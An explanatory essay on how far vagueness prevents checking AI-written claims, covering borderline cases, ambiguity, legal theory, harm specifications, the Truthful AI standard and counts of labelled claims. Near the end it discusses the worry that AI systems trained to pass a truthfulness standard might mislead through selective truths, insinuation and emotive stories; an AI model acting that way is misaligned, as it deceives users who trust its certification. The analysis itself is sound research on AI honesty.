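# How much of AI output verification vagueness actually blocks

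## What vagueness is and when it stops a check

Verifying AI output means comparing what an AI system has written with evidence and deciding whether it holds. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that answer questions and draft documents in ordinary prose. That prose is full of words like "safe", "many" and "sharply", which have no fixed limits. Some people infer that much of AI output can't be checked at all. Others reply that the most harmful errors, such as invented citations and wrong figures, are not vague. The two sides disagree partly about how often vagueness gets in the way, and partly because people use "vague" for several different problems, most of which can be fixed.

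### The parts of a check

A check begins with a claim, which is a single statement that someone can test. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from eleven language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. One claim was that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan. The evidence was a passage stating that users pay nothing, from a source on a list the researchers had fixed beforehand. The standard is the set of rules for what would make the claim true and what counts as showing that it is. Here it included a reference time of 15 February 2026. The verdict was "refuted".

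Researchers often describe the procedure in less detail. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a checking system takes a claim *c* and a collection of documents *D*, retrieves the *K* documents that look most relevant, and returns one of three verdicts: supports, refutes or not enough information. The notation has no symbol for the standard. This omission is usually harmless because everybody applies the same standard without thinking about it. A vague word causes trouble when the evidence is complete but the standard still doesn't determine the verdict.

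### Borderline cases

Philosophers largely agree that a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry puts it. Égré's *Vagueness* (2026) compares the claim that Mary has 11 siblings with the claim that she has many. Counting her siblings settles the first claim but may not settle the second.

The best-known symptom of vagueness is the heap paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. A million grains of wheat make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so after 999,999 removals a single grain makes a heap. Each step looks harmless, but the conclusion is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives a good reason not to define vague words as the ones that generate this argument: most theorists think the argument contains a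 mistake, and finding it would remove the paradox but not the borderline cases.

Philosophers still disagree about what the mistake is. On the epistemic theory, "heap" has a sharp boundary at some exact number of grains, but people cannot discover what that number is. On most rival theories, there is no such boundary. The difference matters little to a checker, because no investigation will produce a verdict on a borderline claim, whether it has a hidden truth value or none.

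A borderline claim, in the sense that matters for checking AI output, stays unsettled because of a vague word even when all the facts are known and the intended meaning is agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an absolute borderline case, meaning that no possible method would settle it. Other cases are borderline only relative to a particular method. Suppose a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if the result is close to the line, turn to a weight-for-height chart. He is borderline relative to each method that leaves the question open, but one of the other methods may still answer it. People can also give up too soon. The question of where a snake's tail begins may seem to have no answer, but an anatomist can find the place by following the rib cage to its end.

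A claim can contain a vague word without being borderline. "Tall" is vague, and a man of 1.8 metres may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, but a man of 2.1 metres is tall, and anyone who denied it would be mistaken about the man or about English. Varzi (2003) makes the same point in *Vagueness* with "bald", which clearly applies to Picasso and clearly does not apply to the Count of Monte Cristo. The ambulance claim isn't borderline either, although "normally" is vague. If half of all callers paid a fee, there might be no right answer, but callers pay nothing, so the claim is false. Égré may well be right that vague words are omnipresent, but the number of vague words in a text is little evidence of how many of its claims are borderline.

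### Five problems that resemble vagueness

An ambiguous claim has two or more distinct readings, each of which may have a clear verdict. The practical test is whether the writer can resolve the problem by saying what she meant. If she wrote "child", she can explain that she meant "offspring" and not "young person", and the check goes ahead. She can't settle a borderline case of "young person" by saying she meant anyone under eighteen, because the ordinary term has no such precise meaning and she would be replacing her claim with a sharper one. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the example of "harmful", which could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and which still has unclear cases after a reader has chosen one of these. Égré instead classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because a vague word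 has many possible sharpenings ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"). He adds that these are close together, whereas the meanings of "bat" are far apart. That difference matters for checking because a reader can usefully ask which kind of bat the writer meant, but not which exact height she meant by "tall".

An underspecified claim leaves out something that the verdict depends on. For example, "Alice is the CEO of Company X" may be true one year and false the next. Niwa and colleagues had a language model restore missing times and comparisons and replace pronouns with names before anyone judged their claims. Such repairs often remove what looked like vagueness. "Tall" can't be checked without a comparison. Changing it to "tall for a professional basketball player" leaves some doubtful cases, but far fewer.

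Evidence is insufficient when a claim is clear but the checker's sources neither support nor refute it. Detectives used to be stuck when a suspect had an identical twin, until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. New evidence can settle a claim like this, but not a borderline one. Yet checking systems routinely give both the same label. *OpenFC* (2026), a project on fact-checking by open web search, uses "not enough information" in its instructions both for claims that are "too vague" and for claims for which no reliable source is found.

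Opinions are harder to separate from vague claims. Niwa and colleagues put subjective opinions and statements about language itself under a separate label, "unevaluable". A pure opinion depends on a preference or value that no evidence can supply. But vague words also leave room for personal standards, since who counts as "old" depends partly on whether the person judging is 16 or 50. There is also no sharp line between a borderline claim such as "this patient is old" and an opinion such as "this patient deserves priority".

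The fifth problem is a mistake by the checker, which is easy to overlook because the output can look exactly like genuine doubt. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, ran an automated checker under conditions designed to make the evidence easy to find. It returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the benchmark marked as supported or refuted. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained in 15 of these cases, and in the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that the system's validation rules then overturned. One claim, which was not at all vague, was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence contradicting this and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. A safeguard detected the mismatch and changed the answer to "not enough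 information".

Published counts often combine several of these problems. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and labelled the debatable ones "ambiguous". The label covers words with several meanings, open-ended wording, documents that omit a full name, and the question of whether "1000" matches "1000.3". Counting the whole group as vague would overestimate how common vagueness is.

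### Eight claims about one medicine

Suppose an AI system writes this about an invented blood-pressure drug:

> A 2021 paper by Harlow and colleagues reported that belvarone lowers blood pressure. The usual dose is 40 mg a day. The main trial began in March 2019. Belvarone was well tolerated in that trial. Researchers in Cambridge ran it. A month's supply costs $30. In an unpublished follow-up, the benefit lasted five years. Patients should try belvarone before older drugs.

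| Claim | What the checker needs | What stops the check |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 paper | The paper | Nothing |
| The dose | The drug's official label | Nothing |
| The trial date | A trial register | Nothing |
| "Well tolerated" | Side-effect figures, and a threshold | A vague word, if the figures fall in the middle |
| Cambridge | Which Cambridge, in England or Massachusetts | Ambiguity, until someone picks a reading |
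| The price | A date and a country | Underspecification |
| The follow-up result | The data | Insufficient evidence, until somebody releases them |
| "Should try" | A view of which benefits, risks and costs matter most | It is an opinion, though one resting on facts that a checker can test |

"Usual" and "main" are also vague, but they don't hinder the check if the label lists 4 mg and the company ran only one sizable trial.

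Whether "well tolerated" blocks a check depends on the figures. If 1% of patients stopped taking belvarone because of side effects, and 1% of those on a dummy pill did too, the claim is supported. If the drug put 40% of patients in hospital, the claim is refuted. If 9% stopped, against 4% on the dummy pill, the claim is harder to judge, partly because it is underspecified. *Measuring the multidimensional aspects of tolerability* (Mitchell, Altshuler and colleagues, 2025) explains that tolerability has several dimensions and is distinct from safety; a safe treatment may still be intolerable to some patients. A checker can specify the patient group, the comparison and the side effects that count, but there may still be no agreed point at which "well" stops applying. In that case, the claim is borderline.

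The US Food and Drug Administration's *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006) takes a similar view of "well-tolerated", calling it "a vague and subjective judgment" without commonly understood parameters. It also objects to "rare", "infrequent" and "frequent", and notes that a specific range, such as a rate below 1 in 500, is more precise. A company could make "well tolerated" checkable by adopting a private rule, for example that fewer than 5% of patients stopped treatment. But only readers who know the rule would learn what the checker has confirmed.

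### When a borderline claim is faulty

A checker cannot refute a borderline claim, because it is not plainly false, but the claim can still mislead, which is the FDA's stated reason for discouraging such words. *Adverse Event Reporting in Randomized Clinical Trials for Multiple Myeloma* (Najjar, McCarron and colleagues, 2023) examined 65 trials of treatments for this blood cancer and found "well-tolerated" or "tolerable" in the reports of 29. Among trials that reported the rate of severe adverse events, the median was 75% for those that used at least one soothing term of this kind and 57% for those that used none. The difference was not statistically significant, but the second group had only six trials, so the comparison had little chance of detecting one. A cancer specialist may read "well tolerated" as "well tolerated for a cancer drug", but a patient who takes it to mean a mild treatment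 will be badly wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more general argument, using the example of a ferry. If the owner concedes that his ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", he concedes that he does not know it is seaworthy. If he then tells passengers flatly that it is, he assures them of something he does not know. The same applies when an AI system states flatly that a treatment was "well tolerated" and the figures are borderline.

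*AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web, already has a verdict for claims that mislead without being explicitly refuted, including some that are true. So a claim is faulty if it is false or would mislead a reader on something that matters. Some borderline claims are faulty, but many are not, such as a claim that a hotel lobby is "spacious", which harms nobody even if readers disagree with it.

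### Three shares

"How much does vagueness block?" could be a question about any of three fractions:

- claim share = borderline claims ÷ all claims
- error share = faulty borderline claims ÷ all faulty claims
- loss share = expected harm from faulty borderline claims ÷ expected harm from all faulty claims

Expected harm is the chance that someone acts on the claim multiplied by the damage if they do.

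Suppose that in the belvarone paragraph the 2021 paper does not exist, the right dose is 4 mg, "well tolerated" is borderline and misleading, and the other five claims mislead nobody. Suppose also that the wrong dose has an expected harm of 90 units, and the invented paper and "well tolerated" have 5 units each. The claim share is then 1/8 (12.5%), the error share is 1/3 (about 33%), and the loss share is 5/100 (5%).

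If we correct the dose and change nothing else, the claim share stays at 12.5%, but the error share rises to 1/2 and the loss share to 5/10, so both are 50%. They rise because one dangerous clear-cut error is gone, although the wording is no vaguer than before. Most surveys measure only the claim share, so they cannot settle how much vagueness matters where the stakes are high.

### Measuring agreement

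To estimate any of these shares, somebody has to sort claims into borderline and clear, and "borderline" has borderline cases of its own. Careful judges will differ at the edges. The usual measure of how well they agree is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of items on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall label frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

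Suppose two judges sort 100 claims. Both call the same 85 clear and the same 5 borderline. They disagree on the other 10, and each judge calls five of those clear. They agree on 90 claims, so *p*ₒ = 0.90. Each judge calls 90% of the claims clear and 10% borderline, so *p*ₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

Ninety percent agreement thus becomes a middling kappa, because when nearly every claim is clear, two judges will agree most of the time by chance. The pair agreed on only five of the 15 claims that at least one of them called borderline. Plain percentages and kappas are easy to confuse in published work. Seo and colleagues report 52.4% agreement between annotators at the first stage of their review, which is a plain percentage, and the corresponding kappa could be no higher than 0.524.

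## Arguments that vagueness is everywhere, and the reply from clear cases

The broadest argument that AI output resists checking has nothing to do with AI in particular. It starts from ordinary words:

1. Nearly every ordinary word has borderline cases.
2. A claim inherits the vagueness of its words.
3. A checker needs a sharp condition that separates the situations in which a claim is true from those in which it is false.
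4. So most claims resist checking.

The classic defence of the first two steps is a lecture by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, though he did not draw the conclusion.

### From vague words to vague claims

Russell (1923), in *Vagueness*, set out to prove that all language is vague. "Red" is vague because colours shade into one another, so there are shades we would hesitate to call red however well we knew English. Scientific units are more precise but still vague. In Russell's day the metre was the distance between two marks on a rod in Paris, and the marks had a width. Even an unusual name like Ebenezer Wilkes Smith has borderline cases, because birth takes time and nobody can say at which moment the name began to apply. "Or" and "not" are vague too, because we explain them in terms of "true" and "false", which are only as precise as the sentences we apply them to. A range of possible facts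 would therefore make any sentence that people actually use true, and that range has no exact edge.

*Russell and Vagueness*, an article on the background to the lecture, discusses two common complaints: that Russell was wrong to call all language vague, and that he confused vagueness with generality. It is mainly the second that matters for checking. Russell defined a vague representation as one that fits several different things, like a smudged photograph that could be of Brown, Jones or Robinson. By that definition "somebody paid the bill" is vague, even though a receipt settles it. But elsewhere in the lecture he kept the two ideas apart. "This is a man" is general because many different people would make it true, and vague because some prehistoric specimens may or may not count as men. Only borderline cases like these make the sentence hard to check.

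Even if every word has borderline cases, very little follows about any particular claim. Russell notes that it is doubtful whether the name "Mr Smith" applies while Mr Smith is being born, and again while his corpse decomposes. But if he was forty in 1910, neither period affects the claim that he paid his rent that year. The claim could have a borderline case because its words do, but that possibility may be remote.

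A statement built from vague words can sometimes be clearly true or false. "Old" is vague, but "she is older than her brother" is clear if they were born two years apart. If someone writes that a drug "won approval in 2015 and was well tolerated", and the approval came in 2019, the sentence is false however we interpret "well tolerated".

The argument fails at the step that demands a sharp condition. A man of 2.1 metres is tall, wherever "tall" begins. If checkers needed sharp conditions, nobody could check the length of a table, since Russell says that even the metre is vague. Russell himself warned against inferring that vague knowledge must be false. He thought a vague belief was more likely to be true than a precise one, because more facts would verify it. You are more likely to be right that a man is tall than that he stands between 6 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in. A checker only needs the facts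 of the case to fall clearly on one side of the condition.

### How often claims fall near a boundary

To reach its conclusion, the argument needs a further premise: that the facts behind most claims lie close to a boundary. This is a statement about frequency, and no analysis of meaning can establish it. For a single vague word, we can write the quantity in question as

borderline share = uses whose facts fall inside the disputed band ÷ all uses

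The disputed band is the range of facts where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. If the band runs from *a* to *b*, and *F*(*x*) is the proportion of uses in which the measured fact is *x* or less, the borderline share is *F*(*b*) − *F*(*a*).

Take the claim that rents "rose sharply". Suppose everyone agrees on the city, the period and the comparison, that a rise below 6% is not sharp, and that a rise above 10% is. The disputed band is then 6 to 10%. How many claims fall inside it depends on which rises people describe as sharp:

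| Actual rises behind the claim | Refuted | Borderline | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 40% | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| Spread evenly from 5 to 12% | 14% | 57% | 29% |

The band covers 4 of the 40 percentage points in the first row and 4 of 7 in the second, although "sharply" is equally vague in both. Someone who studied only the word could not tell which row described a given set of claims.

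The band's edges are also blurred because, as Russell pointed out, nobody can say exactly where the doubtful cases begin. If we move each edge by one percentage point in either direction, the band runs from 7 to 9% at its narrowest and from 5 to 11% at its widest. The borderline share then ranges from 5% to 15% for the widely spread rises and from 29% to 86% for the bunched ones. Uncertainty about the edges therefore makes the borderline share too imprecise to be useful when most cases lie near them, but is tolerable otherwise.

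A defender of the pervasiveness argument could point out that sentences contain many words. If a sentence has ten vague words, each with an independent 1% chance of being borderline, the chance that at least one is borderline is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the chance for each word is 10%, it is about 65%. This seems to me the strongest form of the argument, but these figures overstate the problem, because a borderline word often makes no difference to the verdict, and doubts about different words may well cluster in the same few sentences. The result again depends on how often each word is borderline.

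It is hard to guess which row of the table is more realistic without counting actual uses of "sharply". Writers may reserve the word for rises that are clearly sharp, which would keep most uses out of the band. But a writer who wants a dull figure to sound exciting has a reason to stretch the word, and in a market where rents seldom rise by more than 12%, many uses will be near the boundary.

### Why hard cases look common

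Lawyers had a similar argument in the middle of the twentieth century. The legal realists, a loose group of American scholars, had stressed how often judges must choose an answer because the rules don't determine one. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought some of them had gone too far. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra, which was also Russell's term for the doubtful region around a word. In the penumbra, somebody has to decide, because the facts and the rule don't settle the answer.

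But Hart also argued that general words can communicate only if they have some standard cases that nobody doubts. He wrote that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines." His argument shows that any usable rule has a core of clear cases, but not that the core is large.

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, denied that words could settle even the core cases. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought we could not tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. He also imagined a station that bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train.

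Schauer (2008) replies in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller's examples are puzzling only because the words have clear meanings. The passenger was asleep, and the truck is a vehicle, though one could question whether a vehicle must be able to move. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. Fuller had found a conflict between what a rule plainly means and what it would be sensible to do. This conflict matters to anyone who enforces rules on AI output and must decide whether to excuse a plain breach, but it doesn't make factual claims harder to verify. A checker can confirm that the passenger was asleep without deciding whether he should be thrown out.

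Hart also traced the realists' mistake to a preoccupation with the penumbra. He thought law schools were right to concentrate on it, but said the preoccupation had caused a good deal of confusion in American legal thought. Schauer explains that some realists treated the problems people often litigate as if they were typical of law in general. He adds that Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, had seen this danger himself. In 1930 Llewellyn wrote that litigated cases stand to the mass of disputes as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" stand to normal life.

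Half a century later, Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, offered an account of how such a lopsided sample comes about. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model. Place every dispute on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. The legal standard is a point on this line; the plaintiff wins every case on one side of it, and the defendant wins every case on the other. Neither party knows exactly where their own case lies. Each makes an estimate, with some error, and works out from it how likely the plaintiff is to win. They go to trial if

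*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

Here *P*ₚ is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and *P*_d is the defendant's estimate of that chance. *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of settling, and *J* is the damages. Suppose a trial would cost $20,000 more than a settlement and the damages are $100,000. The parties will go to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

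The parties are unlikely to differ by so much about the plaintiff's chance of winning unless the case is close. Suppose the plaintiff estimates that the case falls exactly on the legal standard, and the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation of the estimation error lower. The plaintiff then puts the chance at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the parties would disagree about the facts by as much as before, but the chances would be about 2% and 0.1%. They would settle, and the case would never reach a judge.

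According to Klerman and Lee, a large body of research confirms that litigated disputes are not a random sample of all disputes. In Studdert and Mello's study of medical malpractice, 10% of the claims that experts attributed to medical error went to trial, against 23% of the others. Priest and Klein's best-known prediction, that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials under certain conditions, has much less support. A sample can also be unrepresentative without consisting of close cases. If defendants know better than plaintiffs whether they are at fault, those who are at fault will tend to settle, and those who are not will be overrepresented at trial.

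There is less evidence on whether the disputes that go to trial are close. Experiments in *The Trial Selection Hypothesis without the 50 Percent Rule* (Thomas 1995) supported the idea that trials come disproportionately from disputes near the legal standard. But *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee 2018) found that settlements and court awards in New York were so similar that there may be little or no selection there, though it also showed that models with selection could fit the same figures.

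Nobody has to pay for a trial to argue about a chatbot's answer, so only the general idea carries over to AI, which is that people are more likely to argue about borderline claims than clear ones. This can make borderline claims seem much more common than they are. If 50 of 1,000 claims are borderline, and people argue about 40% of the borderline claims and 2% of the clear ones, they will argue about 20 borderline claims and 19 clear ones. Someone who sees only the arguments will think that about half of all claims are borderline, when the true figure is 5%. Moderators who hear appeals and philosophers who collect puzzling examples are in this position. The true figure might also be high, but a collection of hard cases is poor evidence either way.

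### Specifying harm in advance

It is much more reasonable to demand a sharp condition when writing a safety rule for an AI system than when checking a claim. Checking a claim requires a verdict on only one case, while a safety rule has to cover cases that have not come up yet, and there may be nobody available to decide the doubtful ones. The concept of "harm" is an obvious test of whether anyone can meet this demand.

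Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can capture harm completely. Let *O* be the correct classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let *I* be the information in the specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about the classification before we consult the specification. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is

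*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*)

which means that some uncertainty always remains. The paper gives only a sketch of a proof. Harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks; a complete specification would lack nothing; therefore no specification is complete.

The first step of the sketch does not hold in general. If someone tosses a fair coin and writes down the result, the coin is external to the note and has one bit of entropy, but the note removes all of it. Young would have to show that harm is different from the coin. The vagueness of "harm" might make it different, but the proof does not rely on it.

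Even if the theorem is true, it sets no minimum on the remaining uncertainty. A specification that went wrong in one case in a billion would satisfy the inequality. Young also says that near-complete specifications are impossible, but this does not follow from the theorem. The pervasiveness argument has the same gap, because proving that some cases must escape a rule does not establish how many do.

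Young also proposes a measure of how unsettled a concept is, called semantic entropy:

*H*(*S_c*) = −Σ *P_c*(*m*) log *P_c*(*m*)

where *P_c*(*m*) is the probability that the concept *c* has the meaning *m*. If "harm" is equally likely to mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage, its semantic entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. But this measures ambiguity, and it can be high when no verdict is in doubt. A chatbot that persuades someone to take a crippling overdose has done harm in all three senses. Young's boldest inferences from the measure, including that no system can guarantee alignment with the true classification if the measure is above zero, appear in the paper as conjectures.

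Young's hospital example is more persuasive. An AI system told to minimise harm must choose between treating one patient with severe injuries and five with moderate ones. It should treat the one if the aim is to limit the worst harm to any individual, and the five if the aim is to limit total harm. No further medical fact would decide between these aims. The hospital could choose one and write it into the instructions, but that would be a decision about values, and other hospitals could reasonably decide differently.

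Engineers face the same problem in formal verification, where a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" hope to extend this method to AI systems that act in the physical world. One objection from sceptics is that the specification is hard to write. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful, somebody has to define "harmful", and a sequence can do damage in many ways, such as by encoding a new virus or being inserted into a human cell. Misinformation is even harder to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

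Supporters reply that a specification doesn't have to capture everything we mean by harm. It can forbid certain states and err on the side of caution. For the DNA machine, a biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would only have to compare sequences with the list, without judging whether they were harmful. In other settings, it may be enough to require that a system always stay in states from which a simpler backup controller could rescue it. Outsiders can also read a written specification and object to it. But supporters have conceded that natural language is too open-ended for this approach, so their reply offers little hope of a provably harmless chatbot.

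I find the reply convincing for the cases it covers, but allowing only clear cases also rules out some acceptable ones. Suppose a publisher lets its AI system write "rose sharply" only about rises above 10%. Every use will be clearly correct, but the system can't use the phrase for rises between 6 and 10%, some of which readers would call sharp. If actual rises are spread evenly from 0 to 40%, 10% of them fall in that range. If they are spread evenly from 5 to 12%, 57% do. A cautious list of DNA sequences would likewise exclude some useful ones. The method is also limited to people writing the rules, since a checker who sharpened the wording of a finished article would be replacing its claim.

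### A truthfulness standard for AI

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) tried to design a standard of truthfulness that a regulator or an industry body could enforce. Ideally, they would like AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which means not lying or using true statements to mislead, and being clear, informative and open about the limits of their knowledge. But they considered this too vague to serve as a standard, because developers would not know what it required and nobody could judge violations fairly.

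Their narrower target is the negligent falsehood, a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The system's reasons for making the statement don't matter. "Unacceptably" and "feasibly" are also vague, but one of their proposals replaces both with numbers. Human evaluators, with whatever tools they need, would score each statement's accuracy between 0 and 1, and so would a set of benchmark AI systems trained to approximate the evaluators' scores. The statement would count as a negligent falsehood only if both scores fell below a set threshold. A low score from the evaluators shows that the statement is probably false, and a low score from the benchmark shows that an AI system could have recognised this.

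The score for a clear statement is the probability that it is true. Evans and colleagues say that for a vague statement, such as "It will happen around 2pm", the score would represent "a fuzzier notion of accuracy". They don't supply a scale, but the prediction might, for example, score 1 if the event happens at 2:00, 0.5 if it happens at 2:40, and 0 if it happens at 5:00. With a threshold of 0.3, the statement passes in the first two cases and fails in the third, and nobody has to say where "around" ends. Somebody still has to choose the scale and the threshold, but they can do it openly and in advance, which is better than leaving each evaluator to decide privately what counts as "around 2pm".

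I see one serious problem with putting everything on a single scale. A score of 0.5 could mean that a clear statement has an even chance of being true, or that all the facts are known and the words half fit them. A checker who records only the number fails to distinguish insufficient evidence from a borderline claim, as does one who gives both the same label. The obvious remedy is to record two numbers, one for each.

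Another idea from Evans and colleagues might suit borderline claims better, though they offer it for questions that evaluators cannot settle, such as how minimum wages affect employment. An AI system would be negligent if it answered such a question flatly, but not if it expressed suitable doubt. By the same reasoning, a system with borderline figures on a drug could report them and add that opinions differ on whether they count as "well tolerated".

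For ambiguous statements, they propose averaging the truth values of the possible readings, weighted by how likely listeners are to understand the statement each way. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. If 80% of listeners would think of height and 20% of volume, the score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This is a reasonable way to judge a system after the fact, but in a live conversation it would be simpler to ask the system what it meant.

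Although they address vague and ambiguous statements, Evans and colleagues think the main aim should be to prevent severe falsehoods, which any well-informed person would judge to be obviously far from the truth. This applies the reply from clear cases to AI. They expect that preventing severe falsehoods would avert a significant fraction of the harm from AI lies, but they give no figures. They suggest building this priority into a system's overall score by counting each statement's falsity as (1 − accuracy)ᵃ. Two statements with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one outright falsehood if *a* is 1, but it takes eight if *a* is 3, so the choice of *a* determines how much borderline claims count. The proposal also includes a tiered system that starts with checks that need few resources and reserves thorough ones for cases that remain uncertain.

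Evaluators applying a standard like this can use only their own best judgement, so they certify that a system is credible, meaning that it rarely says anything they would consider egregiously untrue. Some critics think the word "truthful" is misleading because the standard does not measure truth directly. Developers who train their systems to pass will be training them to be credible. If a system also has something to gain by misleading people, it may switch to methods that the standard doesn't cover, such as selective truths, insinuation and emotive stories. Users could then be worse off, because the certificate would have led them to trust the system.

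Evans and colleagues anticipate part of this worry. They suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would say the system had been misleading. A system that had misled them would then have to admit it, refuse to answer, or say something plainly false. This is clever, but it protects only users who are already suspicious enough to ask.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If an AI system cites a paper that does not exist, any competent evaluator who looks for it will find out, and what is credible and what is true hardly differ. They differ most where evaluators have to rely on judgement, as with borderline claims and the impression left by a set of accurate statements. A standard that covered only clear errors would be easier to trust, but it would do nothing about a system that called a drug "well tolerated" whenever the figures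 left room for argument.

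## How many claims in AI answers lack a settled verdict

Several research teams have labelled claims one by one. In the two broadest counts of AI-written claims, 38% and 20% had no verdict. Neither figure measures vagueness, and no team counted borderline claims separately.

### A count of 1,913 claims

The ambulance claim comes from JSFactCheckBench, a dataset that Niwa and colleagues built from 85 questions, 24 of them about medicine and health. Two models, picked at random from the eleven, answered each question. Another model split the 170 answers into single claims, about 11 per answer. Three professional annotators judged every claim separately, using up to ten web pages that the researchers had collected for it.

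The annotators also recorded how relevant each claim was to the question. A main claim answers at least part of the question, a supplementary claim gives related information, and an irrelevant claim does neither.

| Label | Main | Supplementary | Irrelevant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 (51.8%) | 625 (50.0%) | 54 (30.0%) | 929 (48.6%) |
| Refuted | 70 (14.5%) | 172 (13.8%) | 8 (4.4%) | 250 (13.1%) |
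| Not enough information | 140 (29.0%) | 345 (27.6%) | 74 (41.1%) | 559 (29.2%) |
| Unevaluable | 23 (4.8%) | 108 (8.6%) | 44 (24.4%) | 175 (9.1%) |
| Total | 483 | 1,250 | 180 | 1,913 |

"Not enough information" was three times as common as "unevaluable". All but two claims had at least one page to consult, so the label rarely meant that the search had found nothing. The annotators' guidelines give the example of a claim that the baseball player Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994. The claim is so precise that a page giving only his date of birth cannot settle it.

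Unevaluable claims were most common in the parts of an answer that mattered least. Among main claims, 70 were refuted and 23 were unevaluable, while among irrelevant claims, 8 were refuted and 44 were unevaluable. Someone who asks whether an ambulance is free is therefore more likely to get a false answer than an untestable one. But claims that are less important to the question can still be harmful. For example, a wrong dose mentioned in passing would count as a supplementary claim.

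The counts come from eleven fairly old models, including GPT-3.5, a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a 2024 version of Claude, so the refuted share is a poor guide to current systems. It is harder to guess whether newer systems make fewer unevaluable claims.

The three annotators spent 294 hours labelling the claims, or about nine minutes per claim between them. This cost about $7.50 per claim, so checking one average answer would cost about $85.

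### A larger count from finance

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) used an automated checker to label 77,272 claims. Human labelling would have cost about $580,000 at the Japanese rate. The claims came from 1,440 memos about 30 public companies, written by four AI systems running on much newer models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each system worked from a bundle of official company documents, and the checker compared its claims with the same bundle.

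Across the four systems, the checker verified 43.8% of claims, partially verified 35.0% and refuted 1.4%. It marked 7.4% "unverified", meaning that the claim was checkable but the documents did not settle it. The remaining 12.4% were "not applicable", a label for content that cannot be directly fact-checked. This share ranged from 8.4% for Claude to 19.1% for OpenAI's Codex, although both had the same documents and length limit. The share of a text that can be checked evidently depends on the system that wrote it as well as on the subject.

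Of the refuted claims, about 73% gave a wrong number, 15% got a growth calculation wrong, and 13% wrongly stated that the company had not disclosed something. None of these errors depends on a vague word. This is partly a result of the method, because a checker that compares claims with company documents will mostly catch those that conflict with a documented figure. Still, the errors were frequent enough to matter to readers, since 572 memos, or 40%, contained at least one.

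Vague claims could be among those labelled "partially verified". The checker used this label when the documents supported the central statement but could not fully establish a value, comparison or qualifier. If a memo said that revenue "rose sharply to $4 billion" and the documents confirmed only the $4 billion, the claim might well get this label. Luo and colleagues don't report how often a qualifier was the problem. Human reviewers confirmed 94% of a sample of 200 refuted claims, but the paper still has blank placeholders for the results of its audit of verified claims.

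### Why "unevaluable" does not mean "vague"

The unevaluable label in JSFactCheckBench covers opinions, statements about language, conditional predictions, and claims that use relative words such as "many" or "sufficient" without a standard of comparison. Only the last group resembles vagueness, and Niwa and colleagues don't report its size.

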